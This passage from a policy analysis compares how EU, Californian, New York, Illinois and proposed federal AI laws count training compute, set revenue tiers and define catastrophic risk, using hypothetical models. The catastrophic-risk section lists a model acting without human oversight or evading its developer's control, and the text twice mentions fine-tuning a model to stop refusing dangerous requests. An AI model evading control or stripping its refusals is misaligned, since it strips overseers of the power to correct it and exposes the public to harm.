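As a general principle, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions. The rule in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) is much shorter. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

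| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
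| Training a reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Counts | Not mentioned, but may be a "material modification" |

SB 53 introduces its list with "shall include", so the list may not be complete. A lawyer could argue that generating synthetic data is part of the training run it feeds, and another could reply that the legislature would have mentioned synthetic data if it meant to include it. The statute also gives no method for estimating compute. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's counting rule, so it has the same gaps. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York adopted the rule in amendments of March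 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after release, and *Beyond Training* found no regime that imposes a duty based on it.

**Synthetic data** is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. Epoch AI estimates that this compute was about 25% of the pretraining compute for phi-4, a Microsoft model that learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. A developer in that position would find the compute hard to estimate, because the estimate requires the size of the model that wrote the text, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's. The Commission exempts public data because it may be indistinguishable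 from everything else on the internet, but this appears to let a developer lower its official total by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

**Distillation** leaves a larger gap between the official total and the computation behind a model. In Epoch AI's example, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the student would need 3×10^24 and fall below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's threshold. DistilBERT is a small model from 2019, so the ratio may be quite different for current models.

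However, adding the teacher's compute to the student's would make the rule too broad. Every small model distilled from a very large one would cross the threshold, even one that runs on a phone and does little more than summarise messages. New York's original act did cover models distilled from frontier models, but the 2026 amendments removed that clause.

Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes how a company might use the exclusion in Europe. It trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never offers it in the EU, and sells a student model that is nearly as capable but took fewer operations to train. The Commission's later guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, but they also treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and mention distillation among the techniques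 that make one model hard to separate from another. If the student is legally a later stage of its teacher, its own low total may not exempt it. Harned also notes that the EU can classify a model on grounds other than compute.

**Reinforcement learning** counts under both laws and can add substantially to the total. Epoch AI estimates that for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on V3, this stage took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. That would raise the total from 3.3×10^24 to about 3.9×10^24. The formula can't rely on the number of tokens in the original dataset here, because the model generates many attempted answers for each correction.

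A separate reward model often scores those answers. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count the compute used to train it, but the list of exceptions does not mention the compute used to run it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, cautiously counts the compute from the 32 chips used only to score answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. Another developer could interpret the same guidelines as allowing it to leave that compute out.

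**Failed runs** are easier to deal with. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what the researchers learned from them. If it counted them, a company would have to divide the compute from years of research among its products, and a rival that copied the successful recipe from a published paper would have a much lower total for an identical model.

A developer can also build a model in pieces, for example by training a small model, then adding and training new parts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that each piece may stay under a threshold that the total would cross. The EU closes this loophole by counting the training of any earlier parameters that go into the model, and California's reference to a preceding foundation model probably does the same. A model grown this way can also match an ordinary one with about half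 the compute, so its total can be lower even when all the training is counted.

When a model's compute total includes earlier training, it can be unclear which company the law covers. Suppose a start-up takes another company's model, trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, and adds 10^24 of fine-tuning. The result is a frontier model under SB 53. But the statute defines a frontier developer as somebody who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. The start-up used less than a hundredth of the total, so it probably isn't one. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

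A drafter can avoid some of this by giving later training its own threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new model if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, includes a proposal that would ban training above 10^24 operations in total and, separately, post-training above 10^23.

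### Two honest totals for one model

Model E is a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters. Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0×10^24 operations, and uses another 4×10^23 operations for reinforcement learning. Some of the training data came from a 400-billion-parameter model that generated 1.2 trillion tokens, which took 9.6×10^23 operations at two operations per parameter per token.

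Counting the synthetic data raises Model E's total from 9.4×10^24 to about 1.04×10^25, which puts it above the EU threshold. Under the EU rules, whether the data count depends on whether they were public. If every quantity were ten times larger, the two totals would fall on either side of California's 10^26 threshold, and the statute does not settle which one applies.

The margin of error can matter even more. The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 9.4×10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.2×10^25. An estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 can't establish which side of the 10^25 threshold a model is on. The Commission still asks developers to give the totals in their notifications to two significant figures.

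A developer who wants to stay below the threshold can make several choices that are each defensible on their own. It can use whichever of the two methods gives the lower answer, assume a low utilisation, leave out the chips that scored answers and publish its synthetic data. The Commission requires developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which would let an investigator find a pattern of convenient choices. But regulators mostly rely on what companies report, and a company that reports a total below the threshold attracts no attention. A better rule would make the company count the doubtful items and use the top of its error range. Model E's developer would then have to notify the Commission, and could argue afterwards that the true total was lower.

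### Choosing the number

The Commission chose 10^23 as a level typical of models with about a billion parameters. It estimated the training compute for eight models of roughly that size, and all but one came out at or above 10^23. Its preliminary figure had been 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The tenfold increase came from a decision about which models the law should be concerned with. The earlier list had included several models below 10^23, but the Commission dropped them as unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

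Proposals for international agreements differ by much more. Of the eight in *How to Catch a GPU*, four would make training illegal above a set total of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest limit would have made all three of the 2024 models above illegal to train, while the highest would have let Meta legally use 26 times as much compute on its largest model.

Powers of ten are easy to remember, but a drafter with a list of models can choose a better threshold by placing it in a gap between their compute figures. None of the three examples falls between 6.3×10^24 and 3.8×10^25, so a 30% error in counting compute would not move any of them across a threshold of 1.5×10^25. New models will eventually fill such gaps.

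### The lower number for biological models

Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences because such models have much less to learn. A general chatbot needs enormous amounts of text covering subjects such as languages, law and programming, while a model that designs proteins or genomes learns from a much narrower kind of data and can be far smaller. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of DNA, would use 1.2×10^23 operations, which is just above the lower threshold and less than 1/800 of the general one.

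The lower threshold was also hard to apply because it covered models trained "primarily" on biological data, and the order did not specify whether to measure the mixture by tokens, bytes or the compute used on each part. If a developer trained a model on slightly more ordinary text than DNA, the model's threshold might rise from 10^23 to 10^26, even though it had seen just as many genomes as it would have without the text.

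California, New York and Illinois have not kept the idea and use 10^26 for every model. Adding a lower number to California's or Illinois's law would not be enough, because both cover only foundation models, which must be trained on a broad dataset and be general in their output. Neither law covers Model B, the hypothetical virus model from earlier, however much compute it uses. Both count expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk only if it comes from a frontier model. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and need further legislation, but it too was referring to foundation models.

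The EU's 10^23 figure matches the order's biological threshold but serves a different purpose. The EU treats it as a sign that a model is general-purpose only if the model can generate language, or images or video from text, so a model that produces only DNA does not qualify. The Commission's examples exclude a weather model trained with ten times that much compute. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models contains no compute figure for biology or anything else. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the benchmark the order relies on measures cyber ability.

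## The US model: a compute line combined with company revenue

California, New York and Illinois all use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer's obligations also depend on its revenue. This combination grew out of a 2024 dispute over California's vetoed SB 1047, which critics said would burden start-ups.

### From "or" to "and" in SB 1047

Two versions of the bill defined a "covered model" quite differently. In the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it used enough compute that one would reasonably expect it to match, on general benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the performance test was meant to keep the bill from going out of date as developers learned to build equally capable models with less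 compute.

The test fixed the standard at the 2024 level while the field kept improving. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the test would eventually cover smaller models far from the frontier.

The final text of *SB 1047* (2024) dropped the performance test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model's training had to take more than 10^26 operations and use more than $100 million of compute, at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuned versions had separate thresholds of 3×10^25 operations and $10 million. Developers assessed the cost themselves, as long as they did so reasonably.

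Joining tests with "or" widens a definition, and joining them with "and" narrows it. With "or", a dangerous model escapes only if it passes under both tests, but a harmless model is in scope if it trips either one. With "and", a harmless model has to trip both, but a dangerous one escapes by staying under either. Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated:

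| How the tests combine | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Joined with "or" | 4% | 19% |
| Joined with "and" | 36% | 1% |

Drafters should therefore join the tests with "or" if they mainly fear missing dangerous models, and with "and" if they mainly fear covering harmless ones. But combining tests helps only if they misclassify different models, and the compute and cost tests in the final SB 1047 would have misclassified nearly the same ones. The cost of compute is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation, so a harmless model that crossed one threshold would usually have crossed the other. The cost test would mostly have excluded models whose developers bought compute at low prices, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

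That exclusion would have grown as prices fell. *Legal Considerations* assumed that 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, in which case the cost test made no difference at first. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million implies that the test already excluded models trained with up to about 1.4×10^26 operations. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, that limit would have risen to about 2.9×10^26 operations by late 2026. The bill let a state agency change the compute figures from 2027, but the dollar amounts were set in the statute and could change only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute line to 10^25 operations, the bill would not have covered a dangerous model trained with $60 million of compute.

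The final text also seems to have defined "derivatives" more narrowly than anyone intended. Developers had to consider what derivatives of their models might do, and these included fine-tuned copies if the fine-tuning took no more than 3×10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000 to stop it refusing dangerous requests. A lawyer could have answered that the copy was still a model whose training had taken more than 10^26 operations, but the drafters probably meant the $10 million to be a maximum, not a minimum.

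### Who is covered in the three states

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, uses the company's revenue as a threshold instead of the model's training cost. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

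All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a frontier model, with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly on the risks of using their models internally.

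The penalties differ too. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but the Act itself sets no fine for it.

New York reached nearly the same definition after amending its original act. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used a test much like the final SB 1047's. It required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier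 AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments widened the definition by removing the cost floor and narrowed it by dropping distilled models. The new definition covers a model that took 2×10^26 operations at a cost of $70 million, which the original excluded. The original may have covered a small model distilled from one that cost $150 million, but the new definition covers it only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. Dropping distilled models matters more for safety, because distillation is a cheap way to reproduce a dangerous ability, while few developers can afford 2×10^26 operations.

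Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report incidents and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors.

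### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws are hybrids. An intrinsic test, training compute, decides which developers are covered, and a problem-relative definition, catastrophic risk, decides what dangers they have to manage. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

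- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

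SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Under SB 1047, the source only had to be something other than a covered model or a derivative of one, so a developer could have excused its model's advice by pointing to a smaller chatbot that gave the same advice. SB 53 does not let developers use another foundation model's output as an excuse.

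In other respects SB 53 is narrower and more exact than SB 1047, the vetoed bill. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", with a lower damage figure of $500 million and the undefined phrase "mass casualties". It also included a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. A catch-all covers dangers the legislature didn't foresee, but developers cannot test for a hazard nobody has named. SB 53 has no catch-all, although it adds evasion of control as a separate category.

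The cyber provision covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own initiative, but it may not cover one that helps a human hacker do the same damage. The hacker's direction would probably count as meaningful oversight, and the provision on expert help lists four kinds of weapon but not cyber weapons. Executive Order 14110 covered models that enabled powerful cyberattacks, whether or not a human was directing them. The omission is serious because most attackers would presumably rather direct a model than let it choose its own targets.

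The phrase "single incident" is also a problem. Suppose a model running without supervision defrauds two million people of $600 each. The losses total $1.2 billion, and the conduct would be theft if a human did it, but it is unclear from the statute whether this is one incident or two million. Twenty separate poisonings that each kill five people would probably fall outside the definition, even if the same model gave expert help with all of them.

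SB 53's duties on frameworks and incidents apply only to frontier models. If a developer has one model above 10^26 operations and a more dangerous one below that line, its framework has to cover only the first. The whistleblower provisions use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk but apply it to any foundation model, so safety staff at a frontier developer are legally protected if they report a danger from the smaller model.

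SB 53 also leaves the hardest part of a hazard-based definition to large developers, who must set their own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the outcome to avoid, but the bill does not specify what score on a virology test, for example, would be too high.

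### The proposals in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a company also needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. None of the state laws sets a minimum revenue for that broader category.

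The draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harms to come from a single incident. This would have made it easier to count the fraud and poisonings above, though developers would have needed another rule for deciding which harms to add together. The draft therefore covered fewer companies than the state laws but a wider range of disasters. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

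On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill developed from the draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no revenue floor for frontier developers and restores the "single incident" wording. It also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which closes the cyber gap in SB 53. For every weapon on the list, it replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". A model that gave a beginner a simple but unpublished method for spreading a pathogen would meet the federal wording, but might not meet California's.

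The bill sorts frontier developers by their AI spending and revenue. Both amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
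| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

AI spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so it covers much more than the cost of a training run. The bill would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them.

For very large developers, the hazard-based part of the bill is also stricter than California's law. The outside body would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk, whereas a California developer mostly has to keep promises it wrote itself. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would be hard to change. It also makes decisions less predictable,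 since two competent assessors could weigh the same benefits and risks differently.

The bill, now H.R. 9925, had not become law by the autumn. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress passed H.R. 9925, the federal tiers would largely displace the states' tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's preemption clause.

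### One laboratory under each text

A hypothetical independent laboratory earned $40 million last year and has just trained a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute would have cost about $140 million in 2024 and about $70 million in late 2026.

| Text | Is the laboratory covered? | Does it owe the heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, the bill had no revenue tiers |
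| SB 1047, final version | Yes at 2024 prices, no at late-2026 prices | Yes, if covered |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Only if it is "large" |

Whether the laboratory is "large" under the FRONTIER Act depends on facts that the other texts do not use. If it earned $2 million, $6 million and $40 million in the last three years, its total of $48 million is just too low. If it earned $40 million in each year, its total of $120 million passes the revenue test. It would still need to have spent $1 billion on AI, and this training run accounts for at most 14% of that. With $1.5 billion from investors and a large research staff, it might reach that amount. It would then need a framework and yearly audits under federal law, even though its revenue would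 be $460 million short of California's upper tier.

Even if the model can coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, California does not require the developer to test for weapons skills or write a framework. Its release report can consist of a contact address, a date and a description of the product. The developer must not lie about catastrophic risk, but if it has never tested the model, it can honestly report that it knows of no danger. Its duty to report incidents may begin only after people have been hurt.

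The FRONTIER Act is a little stronger here, even if the laboratory stays in the lowest tier. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply to every frontier developer, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, however small the company. But someone would first have to discover the risk, and the bill doesn't require a developer of this size to do any testing.

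### Defining the company instead of the model

These laws have been moving towards definitions based on the company. The usual argument is that small firms cannot afford much compliance work. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that tying coverage to substantial AI investment spares start-ups unnecessary red tape (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

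A better argument for a company-based test is that many of the duties concern the company and not any one model, such as securing model parameters against theft, protecting whistleblowers and controlling how staff use unreleased systems. A company-based test suits these duties because whether it applies doesn't change with each release. A company also knows its revenue and spending from its accounts, and an auditor can check them without understanding machine learning. A company can't avoid the test by splitting a project among subsidiaries if the law counts affiliates together, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do.

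Revenue, however, measures how much customers pay, not how much harm a model can do. SB 53's findings refer to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also spares smaller companies *at* the frontier, like the laboratory above, from most of the law. A start-up that gives its model away may have almost no revenue even if millions of people download it. Because the test uses annual revenue, it also lags behind a company's growth. If a company's revenue rises from $300 million in one year to $4 billion in the next, California does not treat it as large until the second year is over.

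A revenue threshold can also cover companies that aren't serious AI developers. If a supermarket chain trained a single 10^26 model to answer customers' questions, it would be a large frontier developer in California because its grocery sales count toward the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would cover the chain only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI, which is a more sensible test of whether it is a serious developer.

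But the FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both the spending and the revenue conditions, so it excludes a laboratory that has raised $5 billion, sells nothing and uses its best model only internally. That laboratory would not have to publish a framework or submit to an audit, even though it might be one of the most capable developers in the world and outsiders would know less about its models than about those on sale. Removing the revenue condition would fix this without affecting ordinary start-ups, because very few of them spend $1 billion.

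None of the US texts uses the company test to make up for the weaknesses of compute. A company could earn $30 billion a year, spend $20 billion on AI and have no obligations under these laws if every model it trained used 10^26 operations or fewer. Staying within that limit has become easier now that some leading models need less compute. Covering any developer that has trained a frontier model *or* spent $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI would close the gap. Without the limit to general-purpose AI, the rule would also cover carmakers working on self-driving. Their cars can kill people, but a framework about nerve agents and chatbots escaping human control would not make them safer.

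## The EU model: a compute presumption that can be rebutted or bypassed

Under the EU's AI Act, the legal test is how capable a model is compared with the best ones. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it meets this test. The company can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can bypass it by designating a model that used less compute. Compute has a larger role in California's law, where a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of how well it performs. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the EU law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The test for models therefore depends on a property of the model itself, and named hazards appear elsewhere in the law.

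### From general-purpose to systemic risk

The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models. Under Article 3 of the Act, such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exception caused a dispute in 2026.

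The European Commission's figure of 10^23 training operations is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, and it can be wrong in both directions. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech. It exceeds the figure and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because transcription is a narrow task. A model below the figure can still qualify as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile.

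Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to them. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model.

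Nobody has to find a systemic risk before a model enters the "systemic risk" category. The Act infers the risk from the model's capabilities because, according to recital 111 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. It then presumes those capabilities from the compute. US state laws rely on the same chain of proxies, but the AI Act states it explicitly, which gives a company something specific to argue against. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and kept the threshold for the presumption at 10^25.

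### Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption

The duties fall on the model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks from then, not from the end of training, to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the total, because later training could raise it above the threshold.

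Under Article 52, the provider may send arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines describe two ways to argue this.

The provider can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and strongly recommend details such as the model's design, size and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a disappointing model trained using 1.2×10^25 operations than with one trained using 2×10^26.

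Alternatively, the provider can concede that the model has high capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. It is hard to think of a model for which this would work, since the Act treats systemic risk as a result of high capabilities. The most obvious argument, that safeguards make the model safe, is also ruled out. Under the guidelines, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider must keep managing it. Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards the same way.

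Sending arguments doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts them, the heavier duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

A provider's best evidence against the presumption would be test results from the finished model, but Article 52 has the provider present its arguments with a notification that may be due before training starts. A forecast that a model will turn out mediocre is weak evidence, and few companies will want to write one about a product they hope to sell. Heim and Koessler's two-stage scheme, which selects models by compute and then exempts those that tests show to be harmless, would work better if the Act expressly invited a second submission after training.

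### A category that moves

The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The guidelines confirm that the level for high-impact capabilities is not fixed. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 instead fixed its standard at the 2024 level.

Suppose a hypothetical Model F used 4×10^25 operations and was among the best in the world when its provider notified the Commission in August 2025. A second hypothetical model, G, appears in late 2026. Better training methods let it match F's scores with 2×10^25 operations, but by then the best models are far ahead. The guidelines compare a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so G's provider can argue that G is not among them. If the Commission agrees, G has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model.

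F's provider has no such clear way to remove it from the category. Article 52 lets providers request reassessment of models the Commission designated, but F entered the category through the presumption. Its provider could argue that F no longer matches the most advanced models and so no longer meets the condition in Article 51. But the presumption depends on F's training compute, which will never fall. Two equally capable models could therefore have different duties because one is a year older.

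A moving standard keeps the category from filling up with models whose abilities regulators and researchers have already had time to study. It concentrates on the newest models, which are the most likely to do something unfamiliar. But a model does not become less dangerous when its competitors improve. If F and G can both coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, G can do as much harm in 2026 as F could in 2025, and the only reason to remove G from the category is that other companies' models have improved. The guidelines allow for this to some extent. They provide for the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", so the Commission could decline to raise it while a known danger remained.

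The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced". The phrase could mean only the top two or three, or it could include dozens. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest naming a reference model and comparing others with it on a combined benchmark score. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, and recommend updating the benchmarks and threshold every six months. The regulator would still have to choose the reference model, which is the hardest decision. By late 2026, a great many models would have matched GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but very few would match a reference model chosen from the best of autumn 2026.

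The proposal is one of six external studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, after consulting 15 experts. Others cover compute thresholds, modified models, safety benchmarks and a model's reach. None of the six represents the Commission's position.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first three, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* sets them out, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute. The rest concern:

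- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as one example;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex sets no weights or pass mark for these criteria, so a developer below 10^25 operations cannot be sure that its model will stay outside the category. This uncertainty is easier to accept because the provider of a designated model has the heavier duties only from the moment it learns of the decision. It can also ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. But a provider that crossed the compute threshold and failed to notify has those duties from the date it crossed, and may also be fined.

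The four hypothetical models from earlier sections show how much the power to designate adds:

| Model | General-purpose? | Above 10^25? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a translator trained with 2×10^26 operations | Probably not, because its task is narrow | Yes | Outside the category |
| B, trained on virus genomes with 5×10^23 operations | No | No | Outside, and the Commission cannot designate it |
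| C, a chatbot trained with 5×10^25 operations that can help make a nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Systemic risk, by presumption |
| D, a small hacking assistant distilled from a stronger model | Unclear | No | Outside unless the Commission designates it |

The Act handles A and C better than the US state laws do. It probably leaves out the harmless translator, and its lower threshold covers the dangerous chatbot, though only because of the chatbot's compute, not the nerve agent. The Commission can't designate B, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, because it can designate only general-purpose models and B isn't one.

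Model D is the most difficult case. Even if it is general enough, the Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Exceptional skill at hacking might be enough, since the annex lets the Commission consider evaluations and autonomy. But D's provider could reply that the Act compares general ability, and that D is mediocre at everything else. A criterion that named dangerous abilities would settle the argument. Adding that criterion might not require a new statute, because the Commission can amend Annex XIII through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

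The Commission has been able to designate models, and to accept or reject rebuttals, since August 2025. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### When a modified model counts as new

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, so a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, including before release, and cannot restart that lifecycle by giving a later version a new name.

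The guidelines have a different rule for changes by another company, which becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is again the indicator, and a modification that took more than a third as much compute as the original training is an indication of such a change.

Suppose a software company fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8×10^25 operations to train, on 100 billion tokens of medical text. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the fine-tuning takes 2.4×10^23 operations. That is 0.6% of the original total, below the one-third threshold, so the company does not become a provider. To pass the threshold of about 1.3×10^25 operations, it would need to train the model on some 5.2 trillion tokens. It would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and have to notify the Commission.

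If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the guidelines would set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model that is 3.3×10^24 operations, which this company would reach with about 1.4 trillion tokens. For other general-purpose models it is 3.3×10^22. Companies that modify a secretive developer's model can therefore face a much lower limit than those that modify a well-documented one.

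The guidelines justify a relative threshold on the grounds that training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. This makes the rule fair between large and small models, but compute still isn't a good measure of how much a model has changed. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and it turned an ordinary language model into one that works through problems at length before answering. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's model, the modification would have stayed below the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute.

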